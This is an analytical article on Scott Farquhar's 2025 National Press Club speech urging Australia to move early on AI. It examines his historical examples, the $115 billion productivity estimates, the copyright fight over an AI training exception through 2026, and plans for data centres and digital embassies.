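# Scott Farquhar's 2025 National Press Club address on AI and Australia's future

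## The speech and its argument for moving early on AI

On 30 July 2025, the software entrepreneur Scott Farquhar told the National Press Club in Canberra that Australia had to act early on artificial intelligence (AI) or other nations would take the gains. The Press Club is a journalists' association whose guests give televised speeches and then answer questions from political reporters. Farquhar is best known as the co-founder of Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking teamwork. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, he ran the company for more than 23 years, stepped down as co-chief executive in August 2024 and kept a seat on the board. He now invests through his firm, Skip Capital.

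Farquhar spoke as chair of the Tech Council of Australia, the technology industry's main lobby group. He took over the post from Robyn Denholm, according to Business News Australia's *Tech Council names Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar as new chair*. The council has more than 160 members, from start-ups to global technology companies, and its chief executive is Damian Kassabgi.

Farquhar deliberately timed the speech for three weeks before Treasurer Jim Chalmers was to host a roundtable on Australia's weak productivity growth, with AI on the agenda. Chalmers had asked participants for bold ideas, and Riley, in *News Wrap*, a column for the technology news site InnovationAus, judged that Farquhar had taken him at his word. The government was already receptive to Farquhar's general point that AI mattered. Officials had told ministers that "Australia can't be a laggard" in a June 2025 brief,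 later released as DISR's *Meeting with Scott Farquhar, Chair of the Tech Council of Australia* (2026). The disagreement was over what the government should do about AI.

### The argument

Startup Daily published an edited text of the address two days later as *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism* (Farquhar, 2025). Farquhar begins by arguing that people progress by finding new ways to put energy to useful work, and that each time they do, "what was once hard becomes easy". Crossing an ocean and ploughing a field became easier when energy replaced muscle. AI uses electricity to do knowledge work, so he calls it the next energy revolution.

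Farquhar argues that Australia should act now because, when a technology is new, "small initial advantages can compound over time into unassailable leads". He sees Australia's advantages as its energy, land, strong legal system, good engineers and location near Southeast Asia. In his last major speech, the 2014 Bradfield Lecture, he had mostly wanted the government to leave software companies alone. This time he wanted it "to pave the way" by changing copyright law, supporting data centres and overhauling public services.

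The speech's main image is a scoreboard. In 1991, when Farquhar, then 12, wrote a school essay predicting online shopping and working from home, nobody knew which companies would win. By 2014, most of the winners in software were obvious. He says the scoreboard is blank again for AI.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the state of the industry in July 2025. Five days after the speech, Chalmers wrote in The Guardian's *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025) that about 70 per cent of widely used foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which other products run) were American, and that three American firms held 65 per cent of the world's cloud computing market. By the test Farquhar applied to software in 2014, much of the market was already taken. Chalmers saw more room in AI software and services, where markets are more fragmented.

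Farquhar's argument depends on early advantages compounding, but he explains how that happens only for coal. For data centres, he relies on historical precedent. Each new site could bring in skilled trades and grid investment that make the next one cheaper. But the chips date quickly and customers can move their computing elsewhere, so a country has to reinvest every few years to keep a lead in hosting.

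### Coal, containers and electric trains

Farquhar's first example is Britain. He says accessible coal led to railways, railways made more coal accessible, and the early lead produced Watt's steam engine, Bessemer's steel process, a navy and an empire. This order is wrong, because James Watt patented his engine in 1769 and the first public steam railway didn't open until 1825. Steam engines began as pumps that kept water out of mines, where coal was cheap enough to feed very inefficient machines. Still, the loop his argument needs did exist, since coal made engines worth running and engines made more coal reachable. He omits that other countries later overcame Britain's large and profitable lead. By 1900, less than half a century after Henry Bessemer's patent, the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain.

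Singapore is the more useful comparison, since it was a small country betting on infrastructure. Farquhar credits it with seeing early that container shipping would last, and with opening a container port before most of its neighbours. Its terminal opened in 1972, 16 years after commercial container shipping began in the United States, so Singapore was early only for its region and was using technology that others had invented. It also sat on one of the world's busiest sea lanes and had been a major trading port for well over a century, advantages that Farquhar obscures by describing its starting point as "swampland". He mentions four other well-placed ports in the region that fell behind, but doesn't name them. Australia's own history is awkward for the comparison, since container ships from Europe were calling at its ports by 1969, three years before Singapore's terminal opened. Those ships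 ended their voyages in Australia, whereas ships passed through Singapore on the way to other ports, and no Australian port became a regional hub.

The third example is J. J. C. Bradfield, the engineer behind the Sydney Harbour Bridge, who also championed electric trains and an underground line through the city. Farquhar says critics found electricity unsettling, costly and a threat to steam-train jobs, but the government went ahead anyway. The published text places Sydney's underground "a full decade ahead of New York's subway", but New York's subway opened in 1904 and Sydney's first underground stations opened in 1926. Melbourne had been running electric suburban trains since 1919. Bradfield's railway is good evidence that governments can be right to build despite public unease, but it counts against the argument for moving first, because Sydney adopted a proven technology late and did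 well out of it.

All three cases are successes, so they cannot show how often early movers succeed. Australia has a counterexample in CSIRAC, one of the world's first stored-program computers, which government scientists had running in Sydney in 1949. Their agency turned to other research within a few years, and no computer industry followed. France put online services into millions of homes in the 1980s through its Minitel terminals, but American companies went on to dominate the internet. Farquhar could reply that both countries failed to follow through, which is why he wants government as a partner. That would be a fair reply, but he would be conceding that being early was not enough, and his argument would then depend on whether Australia has the capital, customers and suppliers to sustain a lead.

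### Maker or taker

Farquhar warned that Australia could become a passive consumer of other countries' technology, according to a paraphrase in Information Age. The new industry minister, Ayres, made a similar point soon after the May 2025 election, saying in *Keynote to the AFR AI Summit* that it was against the national interest "to be taker rather than a maker of software, quantum and AI technology". Ayres's phrase is not in the edited text of Farquhar's address, and the Information Age paraphrase is the closest reported line. Farquhar did depart from that text when he spoke. HCAMag's *'Let's build AI capabilities, not wait for them,' says Atlassian CEO*, which calls him Atlassian's CEO although he had already left that job, quotes him adding that early advantages are "almost imperceptible at the start".

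The idea has since spread across politics. The federal MP Hastie (2026), in *Tom Hughes Oration 2026*, asked whether Australia would be "a price taker, or a price maker" in AI. In July 2026 the prime minister, Albanese (2026), took up the same theme at the University of Sydney in *AI in Australia's interests*, where he contrasted "designing it, making it" with merely adopting AI.

Two main parts of Farquhar's programme, hosting data centres and adopting existing tools, would only partly make Australia a maker in that sense. Hosting contributes Australian land, power and construction work to the supply chain, but the chips and the leading models still come from abroad. Farquhar's slogan is that Australia should "export megawatts as megabytes". Ayres used a parallel from mining, in which Australia stops shipping raw iron ore and makes iron and steel at home. Turning electricity into computing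 is a similar step because computing sells for more than power, but the most valuable product, the model, stays with its foreign owner.

Most of the projected economic gain comes from adopting AI, which largely means using technology built elsewhere. According to an industry report on the website of the data-centre company NEXTDC, adopting AI across industries could add up to $112 billion a year by 2030. Home-grown AI products and a regional hub would bring the total to $142 billion, so adoption accounts for nearly four-fifths of it. The Tech Council similarly concluded from its own modelling that Australia's strength would likely be in applications built on other people's models. A country can do well by using others' technology skilfully, and Farquhar's economic case is largely for doing so, although his closing lines are about leading the world.

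### What he wanted businesses and governments to do

"The real economic transformation happens at the application layer", Farquhar said, meaning the products and workflows that people build on top of AI models. He advised business leaders to use AI personally every day, because otherwise they would not understand it. He also told them to redesign internal processes such as customer service, sales and administration, and to rethink their core product by asking how AI could solve the customer's problem ten times better. As an example of a redesigned process, he described replacing his smart ring, which had a failing battery. He tapped a support button over breakfast, and a virtual agent confirmed his size and address and arranged a replacement within seconds.

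He could have cited firmer evidence on customer service. The council's 2023 modelling report describes an experiment in which call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 13.8 per cent more calls in the same time. Those workers kept control of the conversation, unlike in his example, where an agent replaced his ring.

Farquhar thinks governments should follow the same three steps, and he is most specific about the second. He wants every level of government to offer its services through an API, an interface that lets one computer system request data or actions from another. Some already do, so accounting software can file a small firm's tax statements directly and phone apps can show when the next bus will arrive. He cites the courts as a failure. Christian Beck, who runs the legal software company Leap Legal, told him that law firms now use AI to review contracts and search evidence,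 but then have to copy and paste the results into court websites and refresh the page for updates. Farquhar also wants APIs for licences, passports and childcare subsidies, and says the work should take weeks or months instead of years.

Farquhar's diagnosis is convincing, but his timetable is less so. Writing the interface usually takes less time than deciding who may act on a citizen's behalf, who pays when a filing goes wrong, and how dozens of agencies will describe the same thing. Australia has relevant experience with the Consumer Data Right, a scheme that lets people have banks and energy companies share their data with other firms. The Productivity Commission (2025), the government's independent economic advisory body, found in its final report on data and digital technology that excessive restrictions and rules were limiting the scheme's uptake, and recommended simplifying it. The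 Commission also recommended giving the scheme access to selected government data, which is a modest version of what Farquhar wants.

APIs would then let AI agents handle whole transactions. Farquhar's example is planning approval. A council would train an agent on every building application it had ever received, including rejected ones and the changes applicants made. The agent would first help council officers decide within a week of filing. Later, the public could submit a draft to it at any hour and get a percentage chance of success within minutes. A developer could test a block of flats before buying the land. Farquhar believes this would "dramatically increase" the number of homes built without any change to the law, and he proposes the same kind of forecast for visa applicants.

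An early forecast would be useful because applicants now learn of problems when it costs most. But the training data would be a problem. Farquhar complains that planning decisions seem opaque and arbitrary, and a system trained on arbitrary decisions learns to predict them. Zoning rules change, so old approvals can mislead. The records also leave out projects that people never filed, which are the ones he hopes to encourage. A probability also can't replace a decision with reasons that an applicant can appeal. In his article for The Guardian, Chalmers listed bias and legal responsibility for decisions among the questions AI raises. Faster answers also wouldn't change zoning that forbids flats or fix a shortage of builders.

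For the third step, rethinking core services, Farquhar turns to health, which together with education and defence takes about 30 per cent of the federal budget. MetaOptima, a company he tells the audience he has invested in, makes a booth that photographs the whole body with dozens of phone-grade cameras and uses AI to tell moles from skin cancers. Patients often wait three months for a dermatologist, and Farquhar would rather have those specialists removing cancers than searching for them. He asks governments to quickly remove regulatory barriers to such tools. He is therefore asking for lighter rules on a product he would profit from, and he gives no figures for its accuracy. The idea depends on that accuracy, because a scanner that flags too many harmless moles would send more people to the dermatologist and lengthen the queue.

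### Where the $115 billion comes from

Farquhar said that if Australian businesses "simply adopted existing AI tools", the gain could reach $115 billion a year by 2030. He credited research by the Tech Council of Australia. The figure comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), which the council produced jointly with Microsoft, a seller of such tools. The report covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images. Its highest estimate is $115 billion, while its slow scenario gives $45 billion and its middle one $75 billion.

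The modelling starts from an American database that breaks each occupation into tasks. Researchers and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted the tasks by whether they involved language, needed contact between people, followed a routine or required a human by law or custom. The researchers concluded that generative AI could automate 22 per cent of working hours and assist with another 22 per cent. The modelling then values the freed time, assuming that workers move 93 per cent of it to other tasks. A worker who has a tenth of their hours automated and redirects nine-tenths of that time produces about 9 per cent more per hour. Assisted hours are valued 20 per cent higher because the work is better. New products add $5 billion to $10 billion, assuming that Australia's share of the world market for AI software will be close to its share of billion-dollar start-ups.

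The dollar estimates then depend on adoption. The Tech Council of Australia fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in Australia and asked which year on that curve matched generative AI at the end of 2023. If it was 1987, businesses would be using AI for 13 per cent of the suitable hours by 2030; if 1990, 21 per cent; if 1993, 33 per cent. All three estimates work out to roughly $3.5 billion a year per percentage point of adoption, so the headline number is in effect a guess about adoption. Choosing 1993 over 1990 adds $40 billion a year.

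One cautious assumption in the model is that AI stays at its 2023 ability until 2030. The technology has long since passed that level, so Farquhar's phrase "existing tools" is fair to the source. His word "simply" is not fair to it, because the report counts AI as adopted only when a firm integrates it into its processes. The full benefit also depends, according to the report, on total employment holding steady. The published formulas don't subtract the cost of buying the tools or reorganising the work.

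The model gives little support to the idea of unassailable leads. Its $115 billion figure compares an economy using generative AI with one that has none. The gap between the fast and slow scenarios, $70 billion in 2030, is a closer measure of the loss from hesitating. Even this gap is temporary by construction, because all three curves have the same shape and ceiling and differ only in timing, so the slow country reaches the same level about six years later. Only the small item for new products includes a benefit from being early.

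Within days of the speech, an interim report from the Productivity Commission in August 2025 independently put the likely gain at $116 billion within about a decade, almost the same as the speech's figure. The commission kept that estimate in its final report in December, which gives the gain as $4,400 a person. To reach the total, it multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect (14 per cent) by the efficiency gain there (16.4 per cent). This gives a 2.3 per cent rise in multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), which translates into GDP about 4.3 per cent higher. The commission considers larger gains likely but stresses the uncertainty. The studies it reviewed estimate productivity gains of 0.5 to 13 per cent, and the bottom of that range would be worth only $26 billion.

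| Estimate | Extra GDP a year | Reached by | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Council of Australia, slow adoption | $45 billion | 2030 | $1,700 |
| Tech Council of Australia, medium adoption | $75 billion | 2030 | $2,800 |
| Tech Council of Australia, fast adoption | $115 billion | 2030 | $4,400 |
| Productivity Commission, lowest study reviewed | $26 billion | about 2035 | $1,000 |
| Productivity Commission, its own estimate | $116 billion | about 2035 | $4,400 |

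The per-person column uses a population of 26.4 million, the number implied by the commission's arithmetic. A larger population in 2030 would lower every figure in the column. The figures are not wage forecasts.

The two methods produce similar shares as well as similar totals. A third of the 44 per cent of hours that the Tech Council thought suitable for AI is 14.5 per cent of all work, close to the commission's 14 per cent of economic activity. But the council's best case reaches the total by 2030, about five years before the commission's estimate does. If the commission's gain built up evenly, it would be worth about $58 billion in 2030, between the council's slow and medium scenarios. Farquhar's number is therefore a defensible size, but the date he gives for it is optimistic.

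Later estimates have not settled the matter. EY's *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia's economy* (2026) forecasts $95 billion to $116 billion by 2036, but EY aligned its assumptions with the commission's, so the similar result is not independent confirmation. That sum would also be a smaller share of a larger future economy, at most 3.2 per cent of GDP. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reports on a 2026 brief in which Treasury officials were more hopeful. It mentions possible gains of 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, though the officials added that the benefits could take decades to appear. All these figures describe AI's possible total effect on Australia. Farquhar's case for government action most needs a figure for how much of the gain would come from changes in AI policy, which the Productivity Commission said it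 could not directly estimate.

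## The request for a copyright exception for AI training

Copyright was the first barrier to investment that Farquhar named. He wanted the attorney-general to "urgently amend" the Copyright Act, and suggested considering fair use or an exception for text and data mining. Fair use is the open-ended United States defence to copyright infringement, which courts apply case by case. A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission, within stated limits. Farquhar didn't choose between them, and he didn't mention whether owners could refuse or would be paid. He called the present law a barrier to companies "training or hosting" models in Australia, and said fixing it could "unlock billions of dollars" of foreign investment.

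### Why training raises a copyright question

To train a language model, a developer downloads text, removes duplicates and formatting, converts the words into numbers and stores the result. Software then processes this dataset in batches, adjusting the model each time so that it better predicts the next fragment of text. The finished model is a very large set of numbers rather than a collection of texts, although models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. But the developer has to copy whole works to train it, and in Australia the right to copy a work belongs to its copyright owner.

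Australia's exceptions, known as fair dealing, cover only listed purposes such as research or study, criticism, parody and news reporting. Research or study comes closest to AI training, but a company that copies millions of complete books to build a product for sale would struggle to show that its purpose was research or study, or that the copying was fair. A separate exception for temporary technical copies helps little, because developers usually keep their datasets. In its *PC TDM exception Q&A*, the Copyright Agency, which collects fees for authors and publishers, sees no provision that would let developers train without permission. Farquhar also said on television that AI mining of data was "probably illegal under Australian law", as The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025) reported.

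Under fair use, judges would decide whether the training was lawful. They would weigh the purpose of the copying (including whether it was commercial), the nature of the work, how much the developer took, and the effect on the market for the original. A developer would learn only after training whether it had broken the law. With a mining exception, Parliament would decide in advance what was allowed and on what conditions. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission raised the idea of combining the two. Mining would join the list of fair dealing purposes, but a court could still find a particular use unfair. The commission said this would not be "a 'blank cheque'", according to the law firm Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025).

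### Who would pay for an Australian novel

Farquhar's argument is strongest when he points out that copyright law applies country by country. Australian law can't easily reach a company that copies an Australian book in California, yet Australians can still use the resulting model. Farquhar called this "perverse" because copyright holders receive no more money and Australia misses out on the investment.

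| Where the developer trains | Does it need permission? | What the novelist receives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not if a court accepts fair use | Usually nothing |
| Australia, current law | Yes | A fee if the developer buys a licence, or damages if she sues and wins |
| Australia, with fair use | A court decides afterwards | Nothing if the developer's defence succeeds |
| Australia, with a free mining exception | No | At most her royalty on one copy, if the law makes the developer obtain the book lawfully |

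In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book, to settle US legal claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. Australian authors could share in that money only if their books were on the US copyright register.

If developers facing a licence fee in Australia will always train elsewhere, the novelist earns nothing under either law, and a free exception would bring work to the country without reducing her income. There is some support for this in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry from APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers. It complained that no major AI platform had asked it for a licence in Australia in four years. APRA AMCOS was criticising the companies, but the lack of requests also fits Farquhar's complaint that the strict law has brought creators little.

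The argument fails if some developers would pay. The Copyright Agency points out that smaller-scale AI development already happens in Australia and that licences can cover it. A free exception would remove that income. It would also leave the novelist unable to bargain with any large developer that wanted to train in Australia, as at least two later did. The agency wants a compensation scheme outside the Copyright Act for training that has already happened abroad, since neither the present law nor an exception would provide any payment for it.

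### How far out of step Australia is

Farquhar told the Press Club that Australia was an outlier because the United States and Europe had fair use or data mining exceptions. American law was less settled than this suggests. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented no meaningful evidence of market harm, but warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. In February another judge had rejected a fair use defence from a company that copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool.

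Those were trial-court decisions, which don't bind other judges. In July 2026 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said in *Radio interview* that "literally hundreds of cases" over what constitutes fair use were still running in the United States. Farquhar wanted to import a defence whose limits American courts were still working out. His opponents also overstated their side when News Media Alliance (2026), writing to the prime minister with other rights holders, claimed that the US doesn't allow unfettered use of copyrighted content for training without negotiation. Anthropic and Meta had both won on training without negotiating with the authors.

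The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives research organisations and cultural institutions a mining exception for scientific research that rights holders can't opt out of. Commercial developers rely on a wider exception, which covers works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, normally in machine-readable form for works online. Farquhar did not mention this condition. The News Media Alliance letter dismisses European opt-outs as unworkable. One practical problem is that an author can put a notice on her own website but not on every copy of her book that other people have posted. In November 2025 a Munich court found that the wider exception didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had stored and could reproduce.

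Australian reviews gave his case stronger support. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a fair use exception in a report finished in 2013 and released by the government in 2014. The Productivity Commission backed fair use in 2016, and expected reform to help medical and scientific researchers mine text and data. But both reports came well before generative AI, and neither body designed an exception for companies training commercial models. Governments have since rejected fair use more than once, according to the Copyright Agency, which is why the technology companies turned to requesting a text and data mining exception.

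Farquhar holds up Singapore as a model but overlooked its copyright law, the comparison that would have helped him most. Since 2021, Singapore has let companies copy works for computer analysis, commercial or not, provided they have lawful access, and copyright owners can't override this by contract. Japan has had a broad exception since 2019. But the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of film, music and publishing groups, lists Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as places where governments considered weakening copyright for AI training and then declined. Australia is stricter than Singapore, its main regional rival for data centres, but so are many other countries.

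### The defence on 7.30

On 12 August 2025 Farquhar defended his request on the ABC television programme 7.30. Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it's cool to lift Atlassian's IP* (2025) quotes much of the exchange. When the presenter, Sarah Ferguson, told him that artists called AI training theft, he answered that the benefits of large language models outweighed "those issues". He thought that someone who worked with an AI song creator to make something new was probably engaged in fair use. He compared this to earlier musicians drawing on the artists who inspired them. Ferguson replied that those musicians had at least bought the album.

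In her reply, she raised the question of how the developer gets its copy, which Farquhar had left open. Alsup had made the same distinction in June, when he allowed the training but not the pirated library. Farquhar could have answered the objection by asking for an exception limited to lawfully acquired works. Musicians would still receive only the price of one album for material that helps to build a commercial music generator.

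Ferguson then asked whether Farquhar would have accepted another business using Atlassian's intellectual property without paying. "If it had been transformative, yes," he said. He said he would object if someone used it to compete "directly with me", but not if they used all the world's software to help people write better software.

Farquhar's answer is principled, and he accepted a disadvantage by applying the rule to his own company. But he treats "transformative" and "competing" as opposites, when a single product can be both. In American law, a use is transformative when it has a new purpose or character, while competition with the copyright owner comes under market effect. A company could train a model on recorded music, generate tracks that no musician wrote, and sell them to the advertising agencies that used to hire musicians. Farquhar's software example has the same weakness, since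 a tool trained on everyone's code can help a customer build a program that the customer would otherwise have bought.

The Guardian made market harm its main objection. It cited a May 2025 report by the US Copyright Office, which noted that the Supreme Court had twice called market effect the most important element of fair use. The report also warned that a model's output can "dilute the market" for works like those the model learned from, even when the output resembles no particular work. This goes further than Farquhar's concession about direct competition, since a novelist may be unable to identify the machine-written book that replaced hers. Chhabria took the idea seriously, but Alsup did not. The Guardian has a stake in the outcome. Its publisher signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in February 2025, and The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026)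 lists the paper among the supporters of a creators' campaign. That stake doesn't weaken the dilution argument, which comes from the Copyright Office.

Critics proposed that developers pay for the works they use. The technology journalist Chris Griffith, in *Scott Farquhar's AI copyright dilemma*, argued that Farquhar had presented a choice between copyright and an AI industry, when a reasonable fee would preserve both. Griffith suggested one rate for works that developers discard after training and another for works that they keep and reproduce. The Copyright Agency added that AI companies pay for all their other inputs, and that collective licences for AI uses already exist in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

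Individual authors have little power to negotiate a price, because one novel adds very little to a model trained on millions of books and a developer can instead train in a country where it doesn't have to pay. News archives and music catalogues are harder to replace, so their owners should be able to negotiate higher prices. Even small sums would matter to individual authors, whose average income from writing is $18,000 a year, according to the chair of their professional society in the news agency AAP's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026).

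### From refusal to draft law

Farquhar came closest to official backing in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission's interim report asked for views on its proposed exception for text and data mining. But the commission thought the change was unlikely to affect the availability of models already developed overseas, and it was unsure whether anyone would train large language models in Australia at all. Unions and the Tech Council of Australia discussed ways of paying creators around the time of that month's roundtable, but they had not agreed on a scheme by the time the government made its decision.

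On 26 October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. Rowland said "We will not be entertaining" one in *ABC Radio Interview*, after the presenter had named Farquhar as one of those pushing for it. She asked an advisory group of technology and creative organisations to look instead at paid collective licensing, the status of AI-generated material and a low-cost forum for small copyright claims. Asked whether authors could keep their books out of training, Rowland conceded that there was "a lot of conjecture" about whether the law was clear enough. The Productivity Commission also retreated and, by the Digital Creators Coalition's account, now recommends waiting three years before creating any exception specific to AI. The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) reproduces a passage from April 2026 in which ministers repeated that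 they were not considering a text and data mining exception.

*AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) cites Australian Financial Review reports that the companies continued to seek an exemption, offering in return annual payments into a fund for creators and data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. The Copyright Agency's chief executive objected that a fund would leave creators' income to the whim of governments and technology companies. The offer divided the governing Labor party, according to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026).

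A week later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to settle the matter in the speech that also announced wider AI standards. He promised a law to stop companies training AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist had control, including over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. Jenke (2026) reported in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* that the head of the recording industry's association took this as a signal to AI companies "to get on with licensing".

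In September 2026 the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation papers that are hard to reconcile with the promise. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected. In the second, developers would make deals with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover creators in the same industry who had never joined. Under both options, creators would be included unless they opted out. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

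Cash's description is fair for the first option, which would let developers use the work of people they had no deal with. The second is closer to compulsory membership of a licensing scheme, and it would produce payments that Farquhar's request did not include. But under it, a novelist would have to act to keep her book out and would take whatever price a collecting society negotiated, so she would not have the control that Albanese described.

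Parliament's joint committee on AI reported on 24 November 2026. In Recommendation 31, it asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to receive payment from companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. The lawyer Karnika Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted to strengthen copyright while keeping Australia attractive to AI investors. Read literally, the words "in Australia" mean the recommendation would not help a novelist whose book a company has copied in California.

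The opposition supported finding a new way to pay artists, while the music industry still opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control. Bansal expects a draft law in early 2027. Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four days before the committee reported, so a court may have to decide some of these questions first.

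### Whether the change would unlock billions

Farquhar gave no source for the "billions of dollars", and the Productivity Commission's doubts about local training make the figure less credible. Companies' actions since October 2025 are better evidence, and they differ sharply between hosting and training.

AI companies have signed hosting deals in Australia without any change to copyright law. In December 2025, weeks after the refusal, OpenAI agreed to become the first major customer of a $7 billion data centre that NEXTDC plans in Sydney. In September 2026, Anthropic signed its first Australian lease, for part of a hub costing about $30 billion that the Singaporean developer Zerra DC proposes for Queensland's Western Downs. Information Age reported that Anthropic would use it to run Claude, not to train it, unless copyright law changed. These deals do not prove that any money has been spent.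 The Queensland site still needed council approval in September, and most residents who responded to the proposal opposed it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). The residents objected to the data centre itself, however, and copyright did not stop either company from signing, so Farquhar was wrong to describe it as a general barrier to hosting.

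Farquhar has a better case on training. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said in September 2026 that the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until it could get past "the copyright barriers". Anthropic was reportedly considering Australia for its second training base, and its chief executive had reportedly met politicians and data-centre developers there in March and April. Together with the tens of billions on offer in July, this makes it plausible that copyright law is holding back large investments.

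These statements also come from companies bargaining for a change that would save them money, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much they would build. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that the companies were lobbying in Australia because it was a cheap place to set a precedent, not because they planned to put much money into training there. Developers also built their largest models in the United States, where they face hundreds of copyright suits, which suggests that legal certainty is not essential. However, they can argue a defence there that Australian law doesn't give them.

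The fund that the companies offered is hard to reconcile with Farquhar's original argument. He reasoned that changing the law would cost Australian creators nothing, because they would earn nothing either way. Within nine months of the refusal, AI companies proposed to pay creators every year for the right to train in Australia. The creators' representatives thought the terms were poor, but the companies would have had no reason to offer any if the government had granted a free exception in 2025.

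## Data centres under foreign law and the case against new AI regulation

Farquhar's copyright request was part of a larger plan for Australia to do the computing for all of Southeast Asia. In the published text, he named two further barriers to that plan: a shortage of tradespeople, and other countries' wish to keep their data under their own laws. To overcome the second, he proposed "digital embassies", data centres in Australia that would hold another country's data under that country's laws.

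### Why the region might use Australian data centres

According to Farquhar, companies choosing a site weigh the cost of building, the price and availability of power and water, local law, the supply of skilled people and access to advanced chips. He thinks Australia does well on all of these. Singapore, the region's established hub, stopped approving new data centres because it was short of power and land, then resumed in 2022 under strict efficiency conditions. By then developers were building across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which made Johor the rival Australia would have to beat.

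Farquhar's "megawatts as megabytes" slogan makes practical sense, because computing is easier to export than electricity. The Sun Cable project has spent years planning an undersea line of about 4,300 kilometres to carry solar power from the Northern Territory to Singapore. Data travels over fibre-optic cables, which are much cheaper to lay. A signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to get from Sydney to Singapore and back, a delay that matters for share trading but not for using a chatbot. Distance matters least for training, because no customer is waiting, but copyright law obstructs training in Australia.

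Australia's alliance with the United States helps it get advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export rules that gave Australia and 17 other allies nearly unrestricted access to these chips, while capping sales to Singapore and Malaysia. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, but a company planning decades ahead could reasonably expect Australia to remain a favoured buyer.

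Farquhar is less consistent about workers. He says Australia has the "talent density" to build and run data centres, then says it doesn't have enough electricians, plumbers and air-conditioning technicians. He asked unions to support "Tech Trades", qualifications that would take 6 to 12 months instead of an apprenticeship's four years. Graduates could start by working on data centres or installing batteries, and later complete a full trade. That would suit mid-career people who can't live on an apprentice's wage for four years. But the states license electrical work for safety reasons, so short courses wouldn't relieve the shortage of licensed electricians.

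### Power, water and the grid

Cheap power gives data centre operators only a small cost advantage. Running one megawatt of computing for a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which costs about $880,000 at an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-hour. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that AI data centres cost US$50 billion to US$60 billion per gigawatt, including chips. That is roughly $80 million to $90 million per megawatt in Australian money. Five years of electricity would add only about 5 per cent to that cost, so halving the power price would save an operator less than 3 per cent of the total. Operators care more about getting a large power connection quickly.

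The grid would struggle to power many one-gigawatt campuses. In 2025 forecasts for the energy market operator, Oxford Economics Australia estimated that data centres used about 4 terawatt-hours a year on the main eastern grid, or 2 per cent of its electricity. It expected them to use 12 terawatt-hours, or 6 per cent, by 2030. One such campus running at full load would use almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice what the whole industry used in 2025. In the transcript of the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, from December 2025, Ferguson asked Ayres, the industry minister, how much electricity the government's plans would need. He said it depended on the scale of investment and gave no figure.

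Farquhar's description of the power as green is partly right. Renewables supplied about two-fifths of the eastern grid's electricity in 2024, and the share is rising. But Australian solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a one-gigawatt data centre campus would need about four gigawatts of panels to match its use over a year. After dark it would still draw a full gigawatt from wind, batteries, gas or coal. Even so, Australia is one of the few countries in the region able to supply low-emissions computing at scale this decade, according to a report cited in Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). The industry group Data Centres Australia commissioned the report and has an interest in that conclusion, but Malaysia and Indonesia do rely heavily on coal and gas.

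The argument is weaker on water. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, and those that recirculate it instead usually need more electricity. Sydney Water estimated in 2025 that data centres could need up to 250 million litres a day by 2035, in a city that uses about 1.5 billion. Recycled water could cover part of that, but someone would have to pay for the pipes to deliver it.

### How a digital embassy would work

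Farquhar introduces digital embassies as "secure, sovereign cloud vaults" for countries' most important data. He then offers Australia's services to "every business that needs a Southeast Asian data centre". The legal questions are very different for governments and businesses, and they are easier for governments.

Real embassies are a weaker precedent than Farquhar implies. An embassy's land remains part of the host country, and the 1961 Vienna Convention requires diplomats to respect the host's laws. The convention mainly protects embassies from enforcement of those laws. Police can't enter without the ambassador's consent, and nobody may seize the archives. Farquhar's proposal goes further because he wants the data centre to operate under foreign law.

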